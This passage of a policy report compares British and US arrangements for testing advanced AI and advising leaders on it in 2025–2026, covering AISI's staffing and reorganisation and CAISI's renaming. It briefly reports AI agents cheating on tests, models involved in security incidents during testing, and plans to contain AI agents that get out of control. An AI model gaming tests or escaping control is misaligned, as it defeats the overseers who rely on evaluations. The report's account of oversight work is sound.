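Her reporting line is public, but there is no public account of how she used it. The official notice did not specify how often she would meet Starmer, and Markson, Transformer and The Indian Express did not describe any particular finding that she took to him. The claim that holding both posts sped up warnings is therefore an inference from the structure, though a reasonable one.

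The direct route may have been especially useful in autumn 2025. Transformer reported that, soon after Leung's appointment, Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary, Narayan became the minister responsible for AISI, and Beaumont took over from Ilott as its director. Starmer still had an adviser who could explain the institute's findings while the new ministers and director learned their jobs.

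The AI Security Institute could reach ministers through its director as well as by the shorter route through Leung. In June 2026 it advertised for a permanent director whose duties would include advising ministers and senior officials. It also wanted someone who could hold "difficult positions with senior stakeholders where evidence demands it". Keeping the director's route open offered some protection, because a director who disagreed with Leung could tell the technology secretary.

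The post probably also helped AISI deal with AI companies. AISI cannot force developers to hand over their models, so it has to persuade them to cooperate. A chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister can offer a company a hearing for its views as well as free testing. AISI evidently thinks political support matters, since its website lists "Backing from No. 10" among its resources.

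There is little evidence that Leung's appointment changed what the companies did. They had promised the taskforce early access to their models in June 2023, and the AI Safety Institute reported in early 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. The institute's access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 could be due as much to its large technical team as to Leung's connection to Starmer.

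Comparing the access companies gave AISI before and after August 2025 would help settle the question, but the government does not publish the information needed. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government did not give a running commentary on models being tested.

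It is unclear what AISI's access covers. AISI claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Indian Express reports that its researchers get no information about training. Companies may therefore discuss only their safeguards with them. Leung's double post may also have made some companies more cautious, since anything they showed her testers could affect her advice on whether to regulate them.

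Leung's role as the Prime Minister's adviser left her less time for AISI. The official notice did not specify how many days she would spend at each place or name anyone to take over some of her work. Running the technical side of an institute with more than 100 specialists could easily be a full-time job, and she also had to brief the Prime Minister. AISI had other senior scientists, including Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, so its research did not depend on her alone. It is not known whether her second job slowed any testing.

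The June 2026 advert described AISI as having two equal leaders, the director and a chief research officer, who would lead on "scientific direction, technical capability and research impact". At around the same time, AISI's website listed nobody with that title. AISI may have adopted the new structure because it was sharing Leung with No 10, but an institute of 200 people could well have wanted a full-time research leader anyway.

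The dual role also risks mixing independent testing with political advice. When the government released AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quoted Leung under both titles, directly after a statement by Narayan. She praised the Trends Report as the most robust public evidence yet from a government body. Readers could not tell whether she was vouching for AISI's measurements as its technical chief or promoting the government's work as the prime minister's adviser. This is good evidence that the two roles overlapped in public, but it does not show that anyone altered a result to suit Starmer.

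AISI was never independent of ministers. In 2023 the government promised tests free from commercial pressure but made no similar promise about political pressure. Kyle was already giving AISI instructions six months before Leung was appointed. Leung's double post instead threatened the prime minister's chance of getting a second opinion.

Leung helped lead AISI, so it was harder for her than for an outside adviser to ask whether the institute was exaggerating a danger that helped justify its budget. When she helped decide what to test, she would also know which results would be awkward for the Prime Minister. These problems would exist however well she did the job, because they come from the design of the post.

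The arrangement was probably still a good trade-off in August 2025. Starmer needed an adviser who understood the tests, and quick advice from such a person was more useful than a second opinion from someone who did not. This argument would be weaker if the government had a qualified reviewer outside AISI whom he could also consult.

In July 2026, four days after Starmer left office, the Cabinet Office under Burnham announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also contains No 10. AISI's director would no longer have to go through a separate department to reach the prime minister, which weakened one of the main arguments for having the same person work at both AISI and No 10.

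## What happened in 2026 when Britain's prime minister, ministry and chief AI adviser all changed?

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and the same day abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed the AI Security Institute (AISI) since the institute was founded. By the end of September, AISI had a new parent department and a new director. Jade Leung, who had been both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, had left both jobs. Most of the links between AISI's testers and the prime minister therefore changed within about ten weeks, so the second half of 2026 is a useful test of how much the British arrangement depended on particular people.

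### From DSIT to the centre of government

Burnham removed Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and abolished her post. Most of DSIT merged with the business department under Jonathan Reynolds, while the culture department took over digital transformation and online harms, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Kanishka Narayan, Kendall's junior minister for AI, kept responsibility for AI and gained the right to attend Cabinet. Ball (2026) pointed out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that this does not make him a full cabinet minister. He can argue his case there, but he has no department of his own. The business magazine Raconteur reported that he would hold his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new business department.

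On 24 July the Cabinet Office announced AISI's move and the AI Taskforce. Both bodies would belong to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines No 10, a second prime ministerial base called No 10 North, and the core of the Cabinet Office. Patrick Vallance, the Taskforce's chair, had direct access to Burnham, but the Taskforce would report to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary. The government said it had learned from the Vaccine Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government had also cited as a model for its own AI taskforce three years earlier.

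The Taskforce's job was to improve public services, increase growth, direct the government's AI strategy and lead AI adoption across the public sector. The Cabinet Office gave it no explicit duty to deal with dangerous capabilities, and covered AISI's move in one sentence, without specifying whom AISI's director would report to.

In DSIT that person had been Ollie Ilott. According to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, he was responsible for both AI opportunities and AISI. On 10 August Civil Service World reported that he would lead the Taskforce, the growth-focused unit at the centre of government. He therefore knew AISI's testers well, whether or not he still formally oversaw them.

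The government's entry for AISI, *AI Security Institute*, placed it in the Cabinet Office by mid-November. That is consistent with the July announcement, because the new Office contains the Cabinet Office's core functions. AISI's own website was slow to reflect the change. In October its home page still described the institute as part of DSIT, and its careers page was still uncorrected on 23 November.

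### The argument over abolishing DSIT

The critics worried mostly about how DSIT's work was divided, and less about AISI's new home. Tom Loosemore, who co-founded the Government Digital Service, told Ball that the culture department would oversee the government's AI incubator, while the centre would have AISI and the Taskforce. The business department would cover AI adoption and preparedness, along with frontier and emerging technologies. These boundaries are hard to follow, since the Taskforce and the business department both had some responsibility for adoption. Raconteur found a similar split in the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies and would now answer partly to the business department and partly to the Cabinet Office.

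Creating a new department also costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity, according to an Institute for Government estimate reported by Raconteur. The estimate is general and doesn't measure what Burnham's changes cost. According to the think tank's research, Edward Heath created a large Department of Trade and Industry in 1970, and later governments broke up departments of this kind because they were hard to run and their larger sectors crowded out the smaller ones.

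Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, even though his own institute had just moved closer to the prime minister. Matt Clifford, Keir Starmer's former AI adviser, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Clifford had worked in the old system, but he also chaired a research agency that DSIT funded. Kendall had said in January that Britain had two years to secure a foothold in AI, and Raconteur cited unnamed industry estimates that the changes could use up six months of that time. One digital policy consultant told Ball he had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

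Downing Street replied that the merger would make technology an engine of economic growth. In a ministerial statement, Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy", so policy on them should not be confined to one department. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed problems that weighed against keeping DSIT as it was: low morale, perpetual restructuring and slow progress in important areas. Companies were divided. In ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, Mark Boost, who runs the cloud computing firm Civo, welcomed Narayan's promotion but said Britain must not pause.

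The critics' predictions seem to fit the rest of AI policy better than they fit AISI. The institute moved whole, and it kept its name, purpose and minister. People who worked across departments had more to sort out, as a speech Narayan gave on 12 October, twelve weeks after the reorganisation, illustrates. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, he, the culture department's cyber minister and the security minister would lead the use of advanced AI to find weaknesses in government systems. The culture department, the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would work out how to contain AI agents that get out of control. Policy work continued, but one programme now needed three ministers to lead it. It is too early to know whether they will deliver it faster or slower than DSIT would have.

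### New directors at AISI

In June, before Burnham arrived, AISI advertised for a permanent director to replace Adam Beaumont. On 21 August UKTN reported that Henry de Zoete had the job, that Nate Burnikell would be chief strategy officer, and that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ.

De Zoete had already returned to government under Starmer. His official biography lists him as DSIT's investment and AI adviser from March to August 2026. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, described this as a part-time civil service post. He also noted that de Zoete had advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and had been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. Two successive Labour governments therefore employed someone with an unusually Conservative past, which suggests they valued his experience of AI policy more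 than his politics.

The dates are consistent with de Zoete having won the competition that AISI opened in June, but UKTN did not report how he was chosen. If he did win it, the recruitment process was completed despite a change of prime minister and the abolition of the department running it, which would be a good sign for the institution. However, he had already been advising that department for more than two months when the advert appeared, so he was hardly an outsider.

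The date Burnikell became a director is less clear. *Nate Burnikell*, his official biography, still gave his title as chief strategy officer on 25 August. On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham as "AISI's Directors". Burnikell must have been promoted between those dates, unless AISI was using "Directors" loosely to mean its two most senior managers.

AISI had already planned in June to have two leaders, but the director's partner was to be a chief research officer with "a significant body of research work in frontier AI", according to *Chief Research Officer*, AISI's advert for the post. The salary of £230,000 to £240,000, at least £67,500 more than the most a director could earn, shows how hard the government expected the search to be. The government also expected the chief research officer to stay for at least one year, compared with three for the director, although neither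 expectation was binding.

As far as public sources show, nobody had taken the research job by the end of November. The advert required a record of original research, which neither of the two directors who signed the letter to Burnham has. Burnikell, who set AISI's research strategy, is still much closer to the science than an ordinary official. AISI may have dropped the plan for a scientific co-leader, or may still be looking for one.

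### Leung's departure and the empty post

On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would step back from both of her full-time roles at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances". She had advised Burnham for about ten weeks. There is no public evidence that they disagreed, and he said he was "delighted" that she would continue to work in government.

Leung became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, while also holding a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Her Taskforce role gave it an adviser on risk, which its July remit had lacked. But the Cabinet Office did not specify how many days she would work, whether she would have authority over AISI's staff, or how often she would see the prime minister. She could still explain a test result to Burnham if he asked, but making sure he heard about it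 was no longer her main job.

Narayan's tribute shows that the job had grown well beyond testing. He credited Leung with securing an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps companies build data centres. A successor would be responsible for technical advice, diplomacy and industrial policy, and few people are qualified for all three.

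The government promised to appoint a new adviser "in due course". Downing Street was still looking on 22 October, when EconoTimes reported that the adviser would help fill gaps in the No 10 policy unit, the team that develops policy for the prime minister. No appointment had become public by the end of November. The AI Security Institute was still advertising the chance to work with "the Prime Minister's AI Advisor" on its careers page almost eight weeks after Leung left the post.

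A two-month vacancy is not unusual for this post. After de Zoete left No 10 in July 2024, Starmer took six months to make Clifford his AI adviser, although Clifford spent much of that time leading a review for him. The gap between Clifford and Leung in 2025 was only about two weeks because Starmer had a suitable candidate at AISI, but by October 2026 the most obvious internal candidate had just resigned.

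Leung's other job, as AISI's chief technology officer, raises a more serious problem because the Cabinet Office did not name a successor and there is no public record of one since. AISI also lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, in 2026. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called it his favourite job to date, but said he was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a non-profit for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. On 12 October, AISI was inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors on its job board.

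The table compares the main posts in June, before Burnham took office, with the position at the end of November.

| Post | June 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Keir Starmer | Andy Burnham |
| AI minister | Kanishka Narayan, in DSIT | Narayan, attending Cabinet |
| Senior official for AI | Ollie Ilott, in DSIT | Ilott, in the AI Taskforce |
| Prime minister's AI adviser | Jade Leung | No announced successor |
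| AISI chair | Ian Hogarth | Hogarth |
| AISI director | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete, with Nate Burnikell |
| AISI chief technology officer | Leung | No announced successor |
| AISI chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | No announced successor |

The managers and officials either stayed or were replaced within weeks, but the three technical posts appear to be empty. Burnham did not cause these vacancies, since both Leung and Irving gave personal reasons for leaving.

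### Testing, money and the companies

AISI's tests continued, and on 12 October Narayan confirmed that its scientists were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Infosecurity Magazine described this as a resumption, because the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from seeing such models. The biggest threat to AISI's testing in these months therefore came from the US government, and keeping DSIT would not have prevented it. Narayan did not list all the models AISI was testing, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had regained all its earlier access.

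There is less evidence about the staff who do the testing. AISI claimed more than 100 technical staff in both June and October, but the October figure comes from a home page that still placed the institute in a department abolished in July. The institute was still hiring for its red team until the end of September, and its job board had eight listings in mid-October. But without figures for how many people left, nobody outside government can check Hogarth's prediction that the reorganisation would drive civil servants away.

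AISI kept its budget and was then promised more. Mint's *AI oversight* still put the budget at about £66 million a year in September. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October, four days before its annual budget statement. The article did not say how many years the money would cover. It would nearly triple AISI's annual budget if spent in one year, or raise it by about 60 per cent if spread evenly over three.

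The increase shows that AISI had not lost support in the move, but it does not prove that the new structure led to the extra money. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. After these events, almost any government would have come under pressure to spend more. Some of the new money went to bodies other than AISI. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported £100 million for the biosecurity lab, £60 million for an AI-based National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AISI will have to share specialists and ministers' attention with these new organisations.

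Relations with the AI companies also seem to have survived. AISI's access to unreleased models still rested on voluntary agreements with the developers, which did not lapse when DSIT closed. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of their systems, and Google DeepMind offered expertise and research support. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they encourage the government to rely on those companies' products. Still, the companies were expanding their work with the government a month after it lost the official who was its best-known link to them.

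### Reaching Burnham without an adviser

Before July, AISI's technical results could reach Starmer in one step, through Leung. In September, AISI told job applicants in its advert for the red team that it had "direct lines to No. 10", but it was about to lose one of them. The remaining lines depended mostly on position, since AISI was in the same Office as the prime minister's staff, Narayan attended Cabinet, and Vallance could speak to Burnham directly.

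The best evidence that these routes worked is AISI's letter of 29 November, which Burnham quoted to MPs the next day. The adviser's post had apparently been vacant for two months by then, so the institute evidently does not need someone in a double post to deliver an urgent warning. But formal letters are rare, and an adviser in the building also does smaller things, such as correcting a misleading briefing before a meeting or explaining why a dramatic result is less important than it looks. Nobody has published enough about Burnham's meetings to show who did this in October and November.

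On 30 November Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can make decisions on behalf of the whole Cabinet, and those decisions bind every department. This suits a government that has divided responsibility for AI among the centre, the business department and the culture department. For example, if Reynolds wanted a quick deal with a developer and AISI wanted more time to test its model, the committee could make both sides argue their case to the prime minister.

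The committee could also make expert advice less dependent on personal access. Officials circulate papers before a committee meets and record what ministers decide, so Burnham could receive AISI's evidence regularly and in writing, whoever held the adviser's post. But only ministers are members of such committees, and officials and experts usually attend only when invited, so the benefit will depend largely on whether AISI's directors attend regularly. No law requires the committee to exist, so a future prime minister could close it as easily as Burnham created it.

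Burnham may also have been correcting his own July design. He had dispersed DSIT's work to make technology everyone's concern, and Ball warned at the time that the result might be a policy owned by every minister or by none. Four months later Burnham decided that AI needed a forum where he would take charge himself. The Taskforce was supposed to direct strategy from the centre, but its officials couldn't overrule a cabinet minister.

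### Did the institution carry the work, or the people?

AISI's routine work survived because its staff, annual budget and agreements with the companies did not depend on who was prime minister. It was also large enough for Burnham's officials to move it as a unit, whereas a small advisory team in DSIT could easily have disappeared in the merger.

Its connections to the rest of government depended much more on individuals, nearly all of whom had worked in the old system. Narayan and Ilott came from DSIT with the same subject, as did Vallance, a science minister there until July. De Zoete and Burnikell had both been involved in creating AISI, and Leung stayed on part-time. These people already knew what AISI could do and whom to call when it found something. The government did not need to write down how the arrangement worked, and apparently did not, at least in public.

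This is a strength as well as a weakness. Britain had spent three years training a group of people who understood both advanced AI and government, and it could call on them when it needed to. An experienced deputy taking over is a normal sign of a healthy organisation. De Zoete is a less reassuring example than Burnikell, because AISI had promoted Burnikell through a series of leadership jobs, while De Zoete had been out of full-time government work for two years and was available partly because he had chosen to come back.

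The change of government was also a fairly mild test of AISI's ability to survive one. Labour stayed in power, the AI minister kept his job, and a series of alarming incidents gave ministers good reasons to keep funding the institute. A new governing party that distrusted AISI, or wanted to please the companies it tests, could have closed it without an act of Parliament.

Even under these favourable conditions, the technical gap remained. Ilott, de Zoete and Burnikell can run an organisation and get its findings to a prime minister, but the June advert was for a chief research officer who would make the "high stakes decisions about technical focus areas" and be one of the government's main sources of scientific judgement. AISI still has many capable researchers who can do parts of this job. Until one of them, or an outside hire, has the authority to do all of it, two directors who are not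 AI researchers will have to decide which of their scientists to believe when those scientists disagree.

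## How has the United States organised expert advice on advanced AI?

In the United States, the president's AI advisers and the people who test AI models work in different organisations. The advisers work in the White House, in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the National Economic Council, the Office of the National Cyber Director and, at times, in a post created for one person. The testers work in an institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department. The institute's head reports to the president through NIST's director and then the commerce secretary.

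NIST writes standards and takes measurements but does not regulate, so companies have little reason to fear it. But it is far from the president in the chain of command. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amazon took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Amazon evidently thought a trusted cabinet member was more likely to get the White House to act than the government's own testers were.

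### Biden's adviser and the first institute

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who had written books on hacking and AI, became President Biden's special adviser on AI in 2023. He worked with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led on AI, and helped write the executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies and does not need a vote in Congress. This one required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that many operations at the time.

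Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST to help carry out the order, although the order did not mention it. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. She had been a White House economic aide and had worked on the order, so, like Ollie Ilott at the British taskforce, she knew the people who would use her findings.

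Paul Christiano joined the institute as head of AI safety in April 2024 to design and run tests of advanced models. In August the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with AISI, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page. Buchanan also worked on the national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing.

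Buchanan and Kelly divided the work. Kelly ran the tests but had to go through Commerce, while Buchanan had access to the president's staff. The arrangement seems to have worked because the two had been colleagues and the White House wanted the institute to succeed, conditions that were unlikely to last beyond the election.

### Trump's advisers

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so developers no longer had to report large training runs. The institute and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained, because they depended on the Commerce Department's own authority and the companies' consent.

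David Sacks, the AI and crypto czar, was a venture capitalist with ethics waivers covering some of his investments. Michael Kratsios, who had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Sriram Krishnan worked with both as a senior policy adviser. None of the three had a background in testing models for dangerous capabilities. They were mainly interested in competing with China and removing obstacles to American companies.

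Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, worked in government only from April to August 2025, but he was the main staff author of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July. The plan gave the institute new evaluation work and recommended using a NIST consortium of companies and universities, founded in 2024, to develop ways of measuring AI. NIST acted on that recommendation in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

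By then the original team was breaking up. Sacks left in March 2026 to join a council of outside science advisers, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing their work, including the effort to override state AI laws with federal law. But more of the influence had passed to senior politicians and officials who were not AI specialists, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

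Lutnick showed how much power Commerce could have over AI in June, when he imposed export controls on Anthropic that led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios did not mention any test result behind the controls. While Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit, the director of his department's testing institute was holding technical meetings in Washington.

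National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was holding his own technical meetings. He thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A president who gets advice from several offices depends less on one person's judgement than Keir Starmer did on Jade Leung's. But these rivals seem to have disagreed mainly about who should be in charge, and a non-specialist president could not settle a technical question by listening to that argument.

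### Who has run the institute?

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would stay inside the agency.

Kelly had come from Biden's White House, so her departure that February, about two weeks after Trump's inauguration, was unsurprising. It is unclear who ran the institute for the next fourteen months. The headline of SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* refers to three departures by July 2026, but the first could be that of Sacks rather than an earlier head of CAISI. The record is much fuller from April 2026, when the post changed hands twice within days.

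| Head of the institute | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after Trump took office |
| Unclear | February 2025 to April 2026 | |
| Collin Burns | About four days in April 2026 | Removed, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | Late April to July 2026 | Resigned; Commerce gave no reason |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | From July 2026 | Still acting in early November |

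Collin Burns had been a researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he knew more about how companies build advanced models than any other institute head in the table. Accounts of his removal differ. The Commerce Department said it had decided to move in a different direction and chose Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). But the Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

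The Post's version is more convincing because it gives a motive. In February Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use it without restrictions, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. Commerce's version does not explain why the department changed its mind so late. If the Post was right, Commerce had picked a director without making sure the White House knew where he had worked, which suggests the two were talking very little.

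Fall was a politically safer choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held senior research posts in the Navy (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He was an experienced manager of government science but not a specialist in advanced AI. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July.

The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation but did not explain it, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. A Commerce official told reporters that everyone had understood the appointment to be interim. But the department's April statement, as quoted by The Daily Signal, called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership without mentioning a short stay. Perhaps there was a private understanding, but calling the appointment interim would also make his departure after three months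 look planned.

Arvind Raman, who took over as acting director, was already running NIST full-time. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director only two weeks earlier. He had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University. Bennet reported that Raman had been assessing candidates for the permanent post for several weeks. He had not filled it by 8 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

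Christiano provided some continuity under these directors. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to their jointly released lectures, Christiano was head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and still advises the institute, although his main job is now at the Alignment Research Center and he also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Commerce announced his appointment in 2024, but there seems to be no official notice of his departure or present role. Because Christiano was involved in releasing the lectures, a serious mistake about his career is unlikely. If the dates are right, the institute's senior safety researcher served under both presidents and outlasted at least one director.

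### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it.

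Trump's announcement, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of coordinating the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. The Force would also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. Its charter, which The Wall Street Journal had seen, was more specific. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force was to review how companies and agencies report AI breaches and hacks, and recommend how to improve the federal response using existing government powers.

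The Force also has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the federal government should play in overseeing it. If the 120 days began on the day of the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. The published terms do not give the Force the power to test a model or delay a release.

Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. He has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). As head of the intelligence agencies, he can see secret evidence about foreign AI programmes and cyberattacks, to which Sacks's position did not give the same access, but he would need someone else to judge whether a test result was sound.

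It is not obvious who that would be. Clayton's fellow leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent would also take part. Neither Lutnick nor Raman was on these lists, so the department that tests advanced models had no named representative on the body set up to coordinate AI policy.

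A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October created a task force to act as the department's "principal point of contact" with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Nobody has published a similar document for CAISSI.

CAISI's connection to the White House developed separately and less formally. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute. In October, the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI.

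Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters thought the institute might gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could turn out to be right, because closeness to the president makes an institute's advice more likely to be heard but also easier to suppress.

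There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI result. The institute stopped publishing some reports before the October plan, and in August members of Congress were asking why, so the move cannot have caused the halt. But Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to run the institute since the spring, so White House influence is still a possible explanation.

In November the White House replaced Cairncross, one of the arrangement's two managers, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former head of cybersecurity at several large companies. Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. The Force was supposed to report to Trump and Wiles, but within about two months of its creation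 Stephen Miller had also replaced Wiles as chief of staff.

In addition to Clayton's report, Trump has requested one on the risks of AI from his council of outside science advisers, which Sacks joined after leaving his White House post. The president could receive two assessments of the same danger, neither led by the people who test the models.

### What survived the change of president?

The institute continued to test AI systems. According to NIST's late November 2026 web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is still to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate AI abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Kelly's institute had worked on similar risks. CAISSI also remains the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, a description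 similar to the wording of Biden's 2024 memorandum.

The government's access to models grew under Trump. In May 2026 CAISI, which also works with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. An executive order in June aimed to give the government a better view of models before release. It sought some of the same information as Biden's reporting rules, which Trump had cancelled at the start of his term eighteen months earlier.

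NIST's other listed work from 2026 includes a joint exercise with AISI, research on the statistics of evaluations and a study of how to monitor AI systems after release, all of which would have fitted easily into the old institute's programme. CAISI also studied how AI agents cheat on tests. NIST's consortium dropped "Safety" from its name in May, but its six working groups still include one on risks and impacts and another on chemical and biological security. FedScoop noted that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so the fact that these groups still exist does not prove that they do much.

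The institute now also compares American models with those of rival countries and looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that anyone can download. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is an awkward duty for a testing body, because the institute has to defend American companies against foreign regulation while also judging their products.

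Under its new name, the institute has released guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing, so the Associated Press report that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" needs some qualification. Congress was missing the public reports on how safely particular systems performed. CAISI can publish a test of a downloadable Chinese model without asking anyone, but it has access to an unreleased American model only because the developer agrees. AISI also keeps much of its research private, as The Indian Express reported, but CAISI has more need to show the public its results because it has no permanent head and its officials report informally to the White House.

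Several things probably helped the work survive. The agreements were voluntary, but the companies had some interest in keeping them, since free tests by government specialists can find problems that company staff have missed. The institute was part of an established agency and kept many of the same technical aims. Its work on cyberattacks and biological weapons also suited a president who cared more about national security than about AI safety as a cause. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, credited support from both parties and from industry. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the 2025 change as the institute's core mission continuing under a new name.

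CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress and two very different presidents thus kept funding the institute at the same level. But models improved greatly over those three years, so $10 million paid for a smaller share of the testing they needed.

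When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the administration had a new practical reason to want people who could test a model before its release. Few in the White House had seemed to value the institute's small team, but keeping it proved useful. If the institute had closed in 2025, it probably could not have been rebuilt in time, because recruiting such people and getting them security clearances takes so long.

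### How does this compare with Britain?

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's directors since February 2024 | Ilott, Beaumont (interim), de Zoete | Kelly, Burns, Fall, Raman (acting), with a gap in the record |
| Annual budget in 2026 | £66 million, before the extra £120 million promised in October | $10 million |
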